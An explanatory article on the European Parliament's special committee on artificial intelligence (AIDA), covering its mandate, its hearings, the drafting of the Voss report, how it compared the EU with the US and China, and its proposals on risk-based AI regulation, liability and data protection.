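# The European Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA)

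## What was the AIDA committee, and how did it work?

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, or AIDA, was a temporary committee of the European Parliament. From September 2020 to March 2022 its members studied what artificial intelligence would mean for the European Union and what the EU should do about it. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, chaired the committee, and Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wrote its report. Parliament adopted the report on 3 May 2022 as an own-initiative resolution, a non-binding statement that Parliament makes without a proposal from the Commission.

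The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. Parliament, made up of directly elected members (MEPs), and the Council, made up of national government ministers, can each amend a proposal. It normally becomes law only when both approve the same text. Permanent standing committees do most of this work inside Parliament. According to the European Parliament, they deal with legislative proposals and appoint the teams that negotiate with ministers. The plenary, the sitting of the whole Parliament, takes the final votes.

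A special committee studies one subject for up to twelve months, a term that the plenary can extend, and it cannot adopt legislative texts, as the European Parliament explained in *Parliament sets up special and inquiry committees and a permanent subcommittee*. AIDA's members could hear experts, question Commissioners and make recommendations, but the committee could not amend the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which the Commission proposed midway through AIDA's term.

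### Mandate and members

On 11 June 2020, the leaders of Parliament's political groups, the cross-border alliances in which most MEPs sit, agreed on the committee, along with special committees on cancer and on foreign interference in democracy. Renew Europe, the liberal group, had hoped to extend the AI committee's remit to digital business, but the other groups did not agree, according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe (*Group chairs reach agreement on special committees*). On 18 June the full Parliament voted to set up AIDA by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions.

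The remit was very wide, even without digital business. In its *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* (2020), the European Parliament told the committee to analyse AI's future impact on the EU economy in thirteen fields, from skills and health to defence and e-government. The committee was also to investigate the challenges of deploying AI and its contribution to growth, and analyse non-EU countries' strategies. It then had to produce a roadmap with common medium- and long-term objectives and the steps to reach them. Parliament named four Commission documents as the starting point, including the White Paper on AI of February 2020. The finished evaluation was to go to the standing committees, so any effect on legislation would depend on how their members used it.

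The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2020) list 33 committee members by name. Nine came from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), seven from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and five from Renew. The Greens, the conservative ECR and the far-right Identity and Democracy (ID) had three each, the Left had two, and one member was unaffiliated. In March 2022, Maria Niestadt of Parliament's research service put the number of full members at 34 in *Investigation into the potential of artificial intelligence in the digital age*, but 33 members voted on the final report.

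The committee initially had twelve months to cover thirteen fields, which was not long. In *MEPs need to listen to more voices on artificial intelligence* (January 2021), Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, argued that it needed a longer term and a narrower scope. It got the longer term. According to Agence Europe's *Extension of special committees* (2021), Parliament announced on 9 March 2021 that nobody had objected to a six-month extension, which moved the end of the mandate to 23 March 2022.

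### The chair, the rapporteur and the resolutions of October 2020

At the first meeting, on 23 September 2020, members elected Tudorache chair by acclamation (without a ballot). They chose four vice-chairs the same way: Miapetra Kumpula-Natri and Birgit Sippel of the S&D, and Geoffroy Didier and Edina Tóth of the EPP. Tudorache, later one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, set out his priorities that day in the European Parliament's press release *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*. He wanted AI to respect citizens' rights and let industry thrive. He also spoke of a long-term strategy that would look beyond regulation, and of "AI diplomacy", by which he meant promoting a European approach abroad alongside like-minded countries.

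A chair runs the meetings and represents the committee, while the rapporteur drafts its report and leads the negotiation of the text. The European Parliament's minutes (*Procès verbal*, 2021) of a session with four academics on 14 January 2021 show this division of labour. Tudorache opened the meeting and then handed the chair to Tóth, while Voss spoke at the start and end as rapporteur. Tudorache therefore mostly influenced the programme and how the committee presented itself in public. Voss wrote the first draft of the report but did not control the final wording, because members of the other groups could table amendments, and they tabled 1,384.

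Voss had already worked on AI legislation when he took the job. On 20 October 2020, four weeks after AIDA's first meeting, Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI, and he was rapporteur for the one on civil liability. In it, Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even when they were not at fault. For other AI systems, liability would still depend on fault. Ibán García del Blanco (S&D) was rapporteur for the resolution on ethics, in which Parliament called for binding rules on matters such as human oversight, safety, transparency and discrimination, with the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Stéphane Séjourné (Renew) was rapporteur for the resolution on intellectual property, in which Parliament opposed giving AI systems legal personality and distinguished works people make with AI's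 help from works AI generates on its own.

The first two resolutions were formal requests for legislation, which the Commission must answer but does not have to follow. The Commission later proposed a directive on AI liability, with Voss again as rapporteur, but withdrew it in February 2025 because it expected no agreement, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the European hospital federation HOPE.

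All three rapporteurs were full members of AIDA. The European Parliament's minutes (*Procès verbal*, 2020) confirm that they attended the first meeting, and all three voted for the final report in March 2022. The committee therefore started with Parliament's existing positions on three large legal questions and with the people who had negotiated them. That left economic strategy and the EU's place in the world as the areas where AIDA could add most.

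### Hearings and working papers

Members gathered most of their evidence in public hearings, often held jointly with a standing committee. After each hearing, the committee usually published a short working paper with the main arguments and often the positions of the political groups. Six subjects became case studies in the final report: health, the Green Deal (the EU's programme for climate neutrality by 2050), external policy and security, competitiveness, the labour market, and democracy. The committee also held hearings on agriculture and food security (covered in an *AIDA Working Paper*, 2021), transport (October 2021), and AI and bias (November 2021), as well as workshops on law enforcement and public administration.

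The Green Deal hearing, held with the environment committee on 27 January 2021, shows the format. According to the European Parliament's minutes (*Procès-verbal*, 2021), seven experts spoke on two panels. The timetable allowed each expert about five minutes and gave MEPs more than an hour per panel for questions and answers. A schedule like this leaves enough time to state a position but rarely enough to test it.

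The main disagreement was over whether AI would save more emissions than it caused. Clara de la Torre, deputy head of the Commission's climate department, cited an estimate that information technology could cut ten times as much greenhouse gas as it emits. She said the sector produced over 2% of global emissions and that its share was rising. Josef Aschbacher of the European Space Agency described "digital twins" of the Earth, computer models fed by satellite data that policymakers could use to test the effects of, for example, closing coal plants earlier. But Victor Galaz of the Stockholm Resilience Centre told members that little was known about whether AI offered large climate benefits, and that some assessments had been too optimistic.

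Part of the difficulty was measurement. Cathleen Berger, who worked on sustainability at the software maker Mozilla, said that her company had resorted to estimating the energy used in running its products, and she called for regulation on environmental impact assessments in the technology sector. Shereen Zorba of the UN Environment Programme added that 68% of the data needed for the environmental indicators of the UN's development goals did not yet exist. Given these gaps, de la Torre's ten-to-one figure is better read as a statement of potential than as a finding.

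The groups drew different lessons, which the committee printed in its *AIDA Working Paper on Artificial Intelligence and the Green Deal* (2021). The EPP stressed the savings that digital technology brings to other industries. The S&D wanted to require a "green" assessment before any high-risk AI system could be authorised, and the Greens asked for a harmonised method covering a product's whole life cycle. The Left called for "digital sobriety" and longer-lasting devices. ID warned that Europe could become dependent on China for rare materials and proposed recycling all electronic devices. This was close to what the journalist Guillaume Pitron had said about rare metals at the hearing.

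The conclusion of the AIDA report, which the European Parliament (2022) published after the committee vote, includes some of this, notably the concern about AI's footprint. Members called for digital infrastructure that follows circular economy principles, limits on the growth of energy and resource use, and climate-neutral digital infrastructure by 2030. The concluding demands omit the S&D's authorisation test and are much more general than what several speakers and groups had asked for.

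The competitiveness hearing of 23 March 2021 dealt more directly with the dispute over regulation. One panel covered governance and the other the experience of business. Some experts argued that large companies would not risk their research budgets, and investors would not risk their capital, until they knew the rules. Too many rules would also do harm, especially to small firms, which adapt less easily than large ones. The proposed solution was a risk-based approach, which sets legal duties according to the likelihood and severity of harm from a particular use. Truly high-risk applications would need certification and independent audits, and companies could try out new products in "sandboxes", where the legal requirements are more flexible.

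The speakers cannot all have wanted the same thing. The committee's *AIDA Working Paper on 'AI and Competitiveness'* (2021) also includes warnings about discrimination and loss of human control, and a suggestion that codes of conduct for AI developers become mandatory. A few paragraphs later, it includes the argument that the EU should do more to support facial recognition, since otherwise others will develop it elsewhere without proper oversight. The paper attributes none of these points to a named speaker, so readers cannot tell which came from a company with a product to sell and which from an academic. This is a weakness in a document meant to inform legislators.

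Several of the arguments from the hearing closely resemble those in Voss's draft of November 2021. He wrote that the EU should not regulate AI as a technology, and that the type, intensity and timing of any rules should depend on the risk of a particular use. The final report also calls for legal certainty and for fewer administrative barriers for start-ups and small firms. These ideas cannot be credited to the hearing alone, because the Commission had already proposed a risk-based approach in its White Paper. Members disagreed about another suggestion from the hearing, that EU law on personal data might need adapting. In January 2022 they were still arguing over whether to change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

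AIDA met with the employment committee on 25 May 2021 to discuss the labour market. In remarks published by IEU Monitoring, a news service on EU affairs, Tudorache said at the meeting that AI would transform work but that he did not fear humans would be left without jobs. The European Parliament's minutes (2021) list a skills panel that included Ivana Bartoletti of the Women Leading in AI Network, Catelijne Muller of the research and advocacy organisation ALLAI, and a representative of the software company Workday.

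The committee's choice of speakers was contentious from early on. Ponce Del Castillo complained that the committee had shown little interest in civil society, at a time when five American technology companies had declared €19 million in EU lobbying expenses for half a year. She listed the ten outside speakers at the first two hearings, on women and digitalisation and on health. Two came from companies, two from civil-society groups, and the other six from universities, public bodies and a hospital group. It is therefore hard to argue that business crowded out civil society at those two hearings. She was right, however, that no trade union had spoken at either, and none of the seven experts at the Green Deal hearing represented one.

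Niestadt notes that members also questioned the Commissioners for the internal market and for digital affairs. AIDA had been at work for seven months when the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its report was still unfinished, and IEU Monitoring listed it as ongoing after the proposal came out. The committee had begun by preparing advice for a law that had not yet been proposed, but now there was a proposal, which other committees had the power to amend.

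### Studies and contacts with other parliaments

The committee also asked Parliament's policy departments for research. *Improving working conditions using Artificial Intelligence* (Deshpande et al., 2021) reviewed existing evidence on AI's expected effect on jobs and examined EU and national policies, but did not make new measurements of AI's effects on workplaces. According to its abstract at European Sources Online, the study treated AI as a source of both opportunities and risks for working conditions and recommended areas for EU action. Other studies for the committee covered AI diplomacy and AI's role in the Green Deal.

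Tudorache's interest in diplomacy also shaped the guest list. On 15 April 2021, AIDA met jointly with the special committee on foreign interference. The guests, named in the European Parliament's minutes (2021), included three prominent Americans who came as experts rather than lawmakers: Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD; Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology; and Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security.

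Within the EU, AIDA held a meeting with members of national parliaments. IEU Monitoring quoted the argument made there that the EU had to coordinate its digital policies to use its collective weight in the world. The committee also went on missions, Parliament's term for delegation visits. At the committee's last meeting, Tudorache listed them as part of its work, along with the hearings, workshops and working papers, according to the European Parliament's minutes (*Procès-verbal*, 2022).

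### Timeline

The final stage of work on the report was slow. On 10 February 2022, after a hearing with the French digital minister Cédric O, members had agreed on only the first chapter and parts of the second, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss' report*. Six weeks later they had a complete text. The European Parliament's summary, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), gives the plenary result.

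| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2020 | Group leaders agree to create the committee |
| 18 June 2020 | The plenary sets up AIDA, by 574 votes to 41 with 72 abstentions |
| 10 July 2020 | Parliament announces the members |
| 23 September 2020 | First meeting; members elect Tudorache as chair |
| 20 October 2020 | Parliament adopts its resolutions on AI ethics, liability and intellectual property |
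| 27 January 2021 | Hearing on the Green Deal |
| 9 March 2021 | Parliament announces the six-month extension |
| 23 March 2021 | Hearing on competitiveness |
| 15 April 2021 | Joint meeting with the committee on foreign interference |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 25 May 2021 | Hearing on the labour market |
| 2 November 2021 | AIDA publishes Voss's draft report |
| 16 December 2021 | Deadline for amendments |
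| 13 January 2022 | Members debate the 1,384 amendments |
| 22 March 2022 | AIDA adopts the report, by 25 votes to 2 with 6 abstentions |
| 23 March 2022 | The mandate ends |
| 3 May 2022 | The plenary adopts the report, by 495 votes to 34 with 102 abstentions |

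## Why did the report say Europe was behind, and what did it propose?

Parliament had told AIDA to study other countries' AI strategies and to draw up a roadmap, and members used the study to justify the roadmap. The third chapter of the AIDA report compared the EU with the United States and China on regulation, market position and investment. It concluded that the US led overall and that China was catching up fast. The EU had good researchers and was strong in industrial software and robotics, but regulation was the only one of the three areas in which it was ahead.

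### The EU beside the US and China

According to the European Parliament report, the US had no general law on digital technology. It relied on industry-specific laws, guidance to companies and measures that encouraged private investment. China's government had published plans in 2015 and 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it was exporting its surveillance practices through partnerships abroad. Members expected the EU's proposed AI Act to become the world's first regulatory framework for AI.

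The EU's market position was much weaker. When the committee reported in 2022, only eight of the top 200 digital companies were based in the EU. In 2020, 7% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI. Members blamed much of this on fragmentation. An American or Chinese company starts out in one large market with one set of rules, while a European company faces conflicting national laws and 27 national AI strategies. Promising start-ups therefore struggled to expand across Europe, or sold themselves to large technology companies once they had expanded.

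The third problem was low investment. Investors put €25 billion a year into shares of AI and blockchain companies. The US and China accounted for over 80% of this and the EU for 7%, or about €1.75 billion. Members gave no year for these figures. They also cited an estimate by the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, that Europe had an investment gap of €5–10 billion a year in the same two fields.

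| Measure in the AIDA report | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital and private equity, 2019 | €12.6 billion | €4.9 billion | €2.8 billion |
| Public investment in AI per year (EU figure from 2018) | €5.1 billion | up to €6.8 billion | €1 billion |
| Research and development as a share of GDP, 2020 | 3.08% | not given | 2.32% |
| People able to connect to a 5G mobile network (no year given) | 76% | not given | 25% |

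These numbers come from different years and studies and do not fit together well, so they are more reliable as evidence that Europe was behind than as a measure of how far. For example, members cited the €1 billion of public money but also wrote that the EU had invested between €7.9 billion and €9 billion in AI in 2019, without explaining what the larger sum included.

AI use has grown a great deal since then. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Use still varies widely between countries, from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. It varies even more between industries, and data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* puts the information and communication sector at over 60%.

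Private AI investment has become more lopsided, with the US now far ahead of both China and Europe, whereas the committee expected the US and China both to be well ahead of Europe. In 2025 it came to $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web (2026), which took the figures from Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The index also counted 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the US, 639 in Europe and 161 in China. Its figures for Europe cover more than the EU, and its private investment figures leave out Chinese state funding. Investment is also an imperfect guide to results. American models led Chinese ones by less than three percentage points on performance, although American investors had spent 23 times as much.

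Public spending on AI is still lower in Europe than in the US. Stanford HAI estimates that European governments' AI contracts totaled about $3.7 billion for 2013–2024, compared with $20.4 billion in the US, although the American figure also includes grants. The United Kingdom accounts for $1.6 billion of the European total, which supports the committee's view that Brexit had weakened the EU's position in AI.

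### From "digital colony" to other people's rules

In the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), Voss had made the same diagnosis in far more alarming language. He called the global technology race a "fight for survival" and wrote that an EU that failed to act would become a "digital colony" of China, the US and other states. He compared AI to a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. He also wrote that it would add €11 billion to the world economy by 2030, nearly as much as China's GDP. The final text corrects this to €11 trillion.

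The committee kept the diagnosis but removed most of the alarm. The adopted text still warns that an EU that does not act "swiftly and courageously" will have to follow rules and standards set by others, and risks damage to political stability, fundamental rights and competitiveness. Members also replaced Voss's conclusion that the EU must become a global leader in AI with the less ambitious one that it must act as a global standard-setter. The older ambition remained in the title of the roadmap chapter and in the explanatory statement at the end of the report, where Voss still wrote that to be a global power means to be a leader in AI.

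The adopted text also dropped both of the spending figures Voss had asked for. The first was combined public and private investment of at least €20–25 billion a year. The second was about €1 billion a year, for ten years, for a single European research centre that he called an AI "lighthouse". As a result, the roadmap lists many measures that cost money but rarely gives an amount.

### What the EU could and could not do

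Members admitted that the EU did not have the legislative power to carry out all of the EU Roadmap for AI. National governments, for instance, decide what schools teach and set most taxes and research budgets. Members therefore recommended high-level talks between the EU institutions and national governments, and cited the Lisbon agenda of 2000 as an example. The agenda failed in its aim of making the EU the world's most competitive knowledge economy by 2010, but members argued that it had guided policy for twenty years and kept up the pressure on governments to reform.

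The EU now has a process of this kind, the Digital Decade programme. The Commission proposed it in September 2021, before Voss published his draft. Governments write national plans, and the Commission checks them against common targets for 2030. According to the European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026), these plans contain 1,934 measures worth €289.3 billion, including €205.9 billion of public money. Almost half of the public funding is due to run out by the end of 2026.

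### Data, networks and chips

Members wanted more data for European developers, who often lacked enough to train and test their systems, even though most of the non-personal data generated in the EU went unused. They backed the Commission's plan for a single European data space, with separate spaces for individual sectors. In a data space, organisations exchange data under common technical standards. Members also wanted the Commission to clarify who may use data that several parties have created together, and national governments to release valuable public datasets, ideally free and in machine-readable form.

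Data-sharing between companies would remain voluntary and be based on fair contracts. Members recognised that a small firm may lack the bargaining power or expertise to get a fair contract. They asked the Commission and governments to enforce fair terms through competition law and to prevent companies from using data-sharing to disguise cartels.

For cloud computing, in which companies rent storage and processing power over the internet, the committee supported GAIA-X, a project for a shared European data infrastructure. It also asked for more research into "edge" computing, which processes data close to where it is produced. It conceded that edge computing might use more resources than large central data centres. In 2026 the European Commission still described the EU's dependence on foreign cloud providers as significant.

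The committee welcomed the Commission's proposed Chips Act, which aimed to reduce dependence on foreign microprocessor suppliers, but warned that too much investment could lead to overcapacity. So far the EU has had too little capacity, with 9% of the world semiconductor market against a target of 20% by 2030, and the Commission is pursuing a second Chips Act.

Europe has done much better on 5G. Members called for coverage of all urban areas by 2030, and wanted the Commission to set timetables and governments to provide more money for remote places. Basic 5G now reaches 96.8% of EU households, although fibre connections are spreading too slowly.

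The roadmap's best-known target is for 75% of European companies to take up cloud computing, big data and AI by 2030. The Commission had set this target, and Parliament asked it to follow up. In 2026, 46.7% of companies used cloud computing, 39.9% used data analytics and nearly 20% used AI.

### Skills, research and small firms

The target of 20 million specialists in information and communication technology (ICT) also came from the Commission. The EU had 7.8 million in 2019, and the number was growing by 4.2% a year. At that rate it would have only about 12 million by 2030. Members therefore asked the Commission to promote AI courses in all schools and universities and to create a framework describing the AI skills people need. They asked governments to make digital skills part of basic education, train teachers and encourage more women to enter the field, where one specialist in six was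 a woman.

To bring in workers from abroad, members asked the Commission to widen the EU Blue Card, a residence permit for highly qualified workers from outside the EU. They also proposed a single online platform where foreign specialists and European employers could find each other. Keeping people in Europe was just as important, because researchers were leaving for better-paid jobs elsewhere.

ICT specialists held 5% of EU jobs in 2025, half the goal for 2030, and fewer than one in five of them were still women. Agence Europe's *Europe's Digital Decade* says the Commission might revise its target of 20 million specialists because the gap is so wide. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) also calls current progress too slow.

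In research, members replaced Voss's single lighthouse with an alliance of strong research organisations that would share a common plan, attract private investment and bring scientists to Europe. This spreads the benefits across more countries but concentrates research less than Voss wanted. He had complained in the European Parliament draft that the EU's innovation hubs, which help companies adopt digital technology, were "dotted across the continent". In the final text, members instead criticised the vague criteria for choosing the hubs. They also asked for simpler grant applications and enough computing power for universities to train AI models, which was becoming more expensive.

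Members wanted small firms to have easier access to capital, data and public contracts. They asked the Commission to redesign its tenders so that start-ups had a fair chance, and to speed up the capital markets union, a long-running project to let investment flow more easily between EU countries. They also suggested that governments offer tax breaks for advanced research and better access to computers, and proposed a "buddy" system pairing experienced AI companies with newcomers.

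Members asked for more public money in almost every chapter of the roadmap, but also warned that large, undirected investment programmes could waste capital. They proposed that the Commission first study the EU's weaknesses and dependencies, merge its many existing AI initiatives, and then adopt a ten-year industrial strategy with yearly progress checks. This advice was sensible, but it postponed the hard decision about what to fund.

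### Health, environment, transport and farming

The report's most specific proposals for a single sector are those on health. Members asked for a method similar to a clinical trial to test AI before and during its use on patients, with safety checks as strict as those for medicines and medical devices. They noted that AI had already outperformed doctors' diagnoses in several instances, but that the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed its limits in diagnosis. They therefore wanted AI to assist health workers, not replace them. The planned European health data space would let researchers and hospitals share records, which matters most for rare diseases, where no single country has many patients.

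The report asked the Commission to make EU funding and public purchases of AI depend on environmental performance. Members also wanted data centres to publish their environmental indicators, and they called for life-cycle assessments that count the effects of AI from manufacture to disposal. These requests follow from the measurement problem that experts had described at the Green Deal hearing, since without such data the Commission could not tell which projects deserved the money.

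The committee had less to propose for transport and farming. It described AI that smooths traffic, plans shared rides and improves road safety, and asked the Commission to promote transport infrastructure that uses it. In precision farming, sensors and software direct water, fertiliser and pesticide exactly where crops need them and in the exact amounts. Members thought this could cut emissions and chemical use, and asked for guidelines and standard ways to assess these systems.

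### Standards and allies

Technical standards are agreed specifications that let products work together and that regulators can test products against. Whoever writes them can give their own companies a head start. In his draft, Voss warned of a "Chinese standard offensive" and pointed out that Chinese nationals had taken leading positions in the three largest international standards bodies. The committee dropped the remark about nationals and wrote of China's "standards activism". It kept the main evidence that China had signed standards and cooperation agreements with 52 countries. Members objected that several of these standards, notably on government surveillance, conflicted with human rights.

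The report proposed that the EU develop European standards and promote them abroad with other democracies. The Commission would issue its requests to the European standards organisations faster. Academics, civil society and small companies would get more help to take part in setting standards, which large companies can more easily afford to do. The EU would also lead an alliance of "like-minded" partners that agreed on common rules and pooled resources where both sides benefited.

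Members wanted to work with the US mainly through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and commissioners that first met in Pittsburgh in 2021. They wanted to add a parliamentary arm, involving the European Parliament and the US Congress, and a transatlantic working group on AI standards and ethics. The council held its sixth ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, and did not meet in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The plan depended on the US government wanting common rules, although members expected the American approach to remain market-driven.

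### Does it help to regulate first?

Members hoped that the EU's lead in regulation would make up for some of its weakness elsewhere. Voss explained how in his draft, citing the "Brussels effect". A company that wants European customers has to obey European law, and if making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, the company will follow that law everywhere, as many did with the GDPR. European companies would then have a head start in complying with what became the world's rules. Whatever other countries do, one EU law can also replace many national ones, which addresses the fragmentation that members blamed for Europe's weak position.

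The same draft contains much of the case against. Companies have to pay for compliance before they know whether a new product will sell, and Voss warned that overly cautious safety standards could make the first investment look too risky. Heavy testing obligations might make some businesses unviable. Members also accepted that start-ups often cannot afford large legal teams. A European law could therefore bind American companies worldwide and still favour them over small European competitors, because they can spread legal costs over far more customers.

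The committee's figures cannot show whether regulation put Europe behind. The investment gap in the report dates from 2019 and earlier, so the AI Act, proposed in 2021, did not cause it, though older laws may have contributed. Since then, the use of AI in Europe has nearly tripled and private investment in the US has risen sharply, but neither trend isolates the effect of regulation. The Commission's current programme for technological sovereignty includes an "AI omnibus", a package to simplify the AI rules, which suggests that the Commission sees some of the burdens of regulation as real.

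Voss and Eva Maydell, who coordinated the EPP's work on AIDA, returned to the question in a later EPP Group brochure, when the EU already had its AI law. They still argued that authoritarian states would set the rules for AI if democracies did not. They also wrote that European businesses risked being left behind while their Chinese and American competitors enjoyed "incredible funding opportunities", and they again called for more investment.

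## What did the report say about AI's risks and how to regulate them?

The committee treated AI as a tool that can do harm in particular uses, and based its proposed rules on that view. In paragraphs 12 to 19 of the final European Parliament report, members described AI as software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue goals that people set. From the 1950s to the 1990s, developers mostly turned experts' knowledge into rules for machines to follow. Since the 2000s, most systems have instead learned patterns from large amounts of data, which makes them more powerful but harder to explain.

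### A tool for narrow tasks

Members wrote that even modern AI could only solve clearly defined tasks in niches such as chess or image recognition. They gave the example of self-driving cars, which combine several single-task systems to build a three-dimensional map of their surroundings. They called general AI, superintelligence and the "singularity" (a point at which machine intelligence outgrows human understanding) "hypothetical concepts", and noted doubts about whether current technology and scientific laws allowed them.

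In paragraph 13 of the European Parliament draft, Voss had described the fear of power shifting from humans to AI and machines that "could even break free from human control", though he thought this very doubtful. The committee removed the reference to control, saying only that machines might outperform human intelligence in many areas. It added that legislators had to deal with harm AI was already doing, such as racial and sex discrimination by systems without safeguards.

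The claim about narrow tasks was already debatable in 2022, because OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could write, translate and answer questions. By late 2026, a single model could carry out long software projects, prove mathematical theorems and find security flaws. Governments were by then treating loss of human control as a practical concern.

The committee's attention to present harms has aged better. Members explained that bias can come from training data that under-represents vulnerable groups, from the way developers define a task, or from a lack of diversity among developers. Voss had called attempts to remove all bias "frequently misguided", since no data set is free of it. Members agreed that bias could not always be removed completely, but they wanted more transparent data and algorithms and suggested mandatory human rights checks early in development.

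The report also acknowledged in paragraph 85 that experts disagreed about AI's future impact. It therefore said legislators should take account of the precautionary principle, which allows action before harm is proven. It did not apply this reasoning to superintelligence, where the uncertainty was greatest.

### From classification to compensation

Regulation would begin by classifying each system. Under paragraph 134, a system's risk class depends on its concrete use and context, and on the nature, probability, severity and potential irreversibility of the harm it could do to fundamental rights or to health and safety. The same image-recognition software could therefore be low-risk in a photo album and high-risk in a hospital. Voss had also wanted to consider a system's complexity, autonomy and techniques, but the committee dropped those criteria.

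Before a system went on sale, its developer would have to assess the risks against clear standards and examine the dangers to personal data. Outside assessors would also check the system, and it would carry a CE mark, the label for goods that meet EU requirements. Market surveillance authorities would keep checking products afterwards. The outside assessment was a significant addition, because Voss had thought self-assessment and market surveillance sufficient, with later enforcement for high-risk systems.

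Developers could also test a system under the authorities' supervision in a sandbox of the kind suggested at the competitiveness hearing. Members hoped this would help with the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law.

Developers of high-risk systems would keep secure logs of what their algorithms did and, where relevant, build in "stop buttons" that let a person halt the system safely at any moment. Voss had called these "kill switches".

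Some of these demands conflict with what members wrote elsewhere. In paragraph 142 they wanted humans always to be able to understand a system's output and reasoning, but in paragraph 139 they accepted that explainability might not be possible in every instance. They also wanted a human "in the loop" who could intervene, but had conceded in paragraph 57 that this is not feasible in all cases. A stop button only helps if someone realises in time that they should press it, and people can come to trust a system more than their own judgement and lose the practice they need to catch its mistakes. Voss had noted that investigators cited such over-reliance as a major factor in several aircraft crashes.

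Compensation would depend on the system's class. High-risk systems would fall under strict liability, as Parliament had requested in October 2020, and would require insurance. For all other systems, courts would presume the operator was at fault unless it proved that it had met its duty of care. This presumption helps injured people, who can rarely see how a system works or how its operator ran it. Members thought existing product liability law and national rules could cover most cases with adjustments, such as broadening the definition of "product" to include software.

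Suppose a system that looks for tumours in hospital scans misses one and delays a patient's treatment. The committee did not list the high-risk uses, but this one would almost certainly qualify, because the harm could be severe and irreversible. The developer would have assessed the danger of missed tumours before selling the system, and an outside body would have checked it. A doctor would still have overseen the diagnosis, since members wanted professional oversight of all medical AI. After the injury, the logs would help show what the system had reported. The patient would have to prove that the missed tumour led to harm, but not that anyone had been careless, and insurance would cover the compensation.

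If a low-risk scheduling tool had caused the delay by giving the patient a late appointment, the court would presume that the hospital, as operator, was at fault. The hospital could avoid paying by proving that it had chosen and supervised the tool with proper care, and the patient might then get nothing. Members saw a similar problem, and in paragraph 252 they asked that any future reform cover harm to patients who go without care because of an AI recommendation.

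It is less clear who would pay for the missed tumour. In the draft, Voss directed claims at the operator, who controls the risks and can often prevent harm at the lowest cost. In the final version, the paragraph on strict liability does not specify who would be liable. It could be the hospital that runs the system or the developer that trains and updates it. Members wanted to protect both patients and the doctors who use AI, and they asked for guidance on how liability law applies to medical AI, which suggests they knew the question was still open.

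### How the committee changed the rules

Members changed Voss's position on six important points. The numbers in brackets refer to paragraphs.

| Subject | Draft report, November 2021 | AIDA report, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI is risky | The vast majority of systems are almost or completely risk-free; very few uses are risky (14) | The majority of systems are low-risk; some uses are risky (17) |
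| Low-risk uses | Businesses should regulate themselves (108) | Many uses may require transparency towards users (133) |
| AI sold between businesses | Small firms and start-ups would benefit from an exemption (110) | No exemption; smaller firms may need legal protection from dominant ones (136) |
| Supervision | A European AI Board (104) | Consistent EU-wide enforcement, with no AI Board (127) |
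| Biometrics | Can be "highly appropriate and beneficial" (62) | Can be intrusive and damaging, or beneficial (87) |
| Social scoring | Unrestricted, large-scale scoring by public authorities conflicts with European values (64) | Any scoring by public authorities does, as does its use by companies or individuals (89) |

On every subject except supervision, the committee moved away from Voss's preference for light regulation. The change on low-risk uses affects the most products. Under the draft, a law would have covered only a small number of dangerous uses. After the change, transparency duties could also apply to an ordinary customer-service chatbot. In paragraph 227, members suggested giving consumers the right to know whether they are dealing with an AI system, so that they could insist on human review of its decisions.

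Voss wanted to exempt business-to-business AI because companies can settle liability by contract, and because new legal duties are hardest on small firms. Members accepted that contracts are often quicker and cheaper. But a dominant supplier can lock a small customer into its technology or know far more than the customer about the product. To keep compliance affordable, members preferred standards and guidance that small firms would help write and could use for free.

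In the draft, Voss preferred supervision by a board to a "costly new EU Agency for AI". He listed the board's members, including national AI authorities, data protection regulators, consumer representatives and standards organisations. The committee recommended consultation forums and consistent enforcement but did not say which body should be in charge.

Voss had illustrated the benefits of biometrics, which identify people by features such as their face, voice or fingerprints. His examples ranged from finding victims of human trafficking to penalising illegal parking. The committee deleted them all and left one short paragraph with no clear position.

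Some ideas that appear only in the final text may still have come from Voss. He had to shorten his official draft to fit a character limit, and he announced that he would propose the missing paragraphs as amendments.

The wording also differs between languages. In the European Parliament's English summary of the adopted resolution, members were convinced that "it is not always AI as a technology" that needs regulation. The Polish version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022) lacks the word "always", as Voss's draft did, and retains his statement that developers of high-risk AI should at least have to keep logs. Both wordings are probably left over from the translation of the draft.

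### Personal data

Voss argued in paragraph 59 of his draft that autonomous AI systems were "at odds with" parts of the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a company that collects personal data for one purpose cannot freely use it for another (purpose limitation) and may collect only what it needs (data minimisation). Machine learning developers often want to collect more data and reuse it, since more data can improve a system and new uses may emerge only later. Voss also blamed consent rules for delays in medical research and suggested that overly strict data protection could cause bias by leaving developers with too little data.

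The committee concentrated on how authorities apply the GDPR and left out the claim that AI conflicts with the law's principles. In paragraphs 153 to 156, members asked for the GDPR to be interpreted the same way across the EU and for data protection authorities to have more technical expertise. They wanted the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, to publish guidance on sending data outside the EU and on anonymisation. Companies and researchers often chose not to share data because they could not tell whether they had made it anonymous enough. The guidance would cover specific situations and include a checklist of all the requirements.

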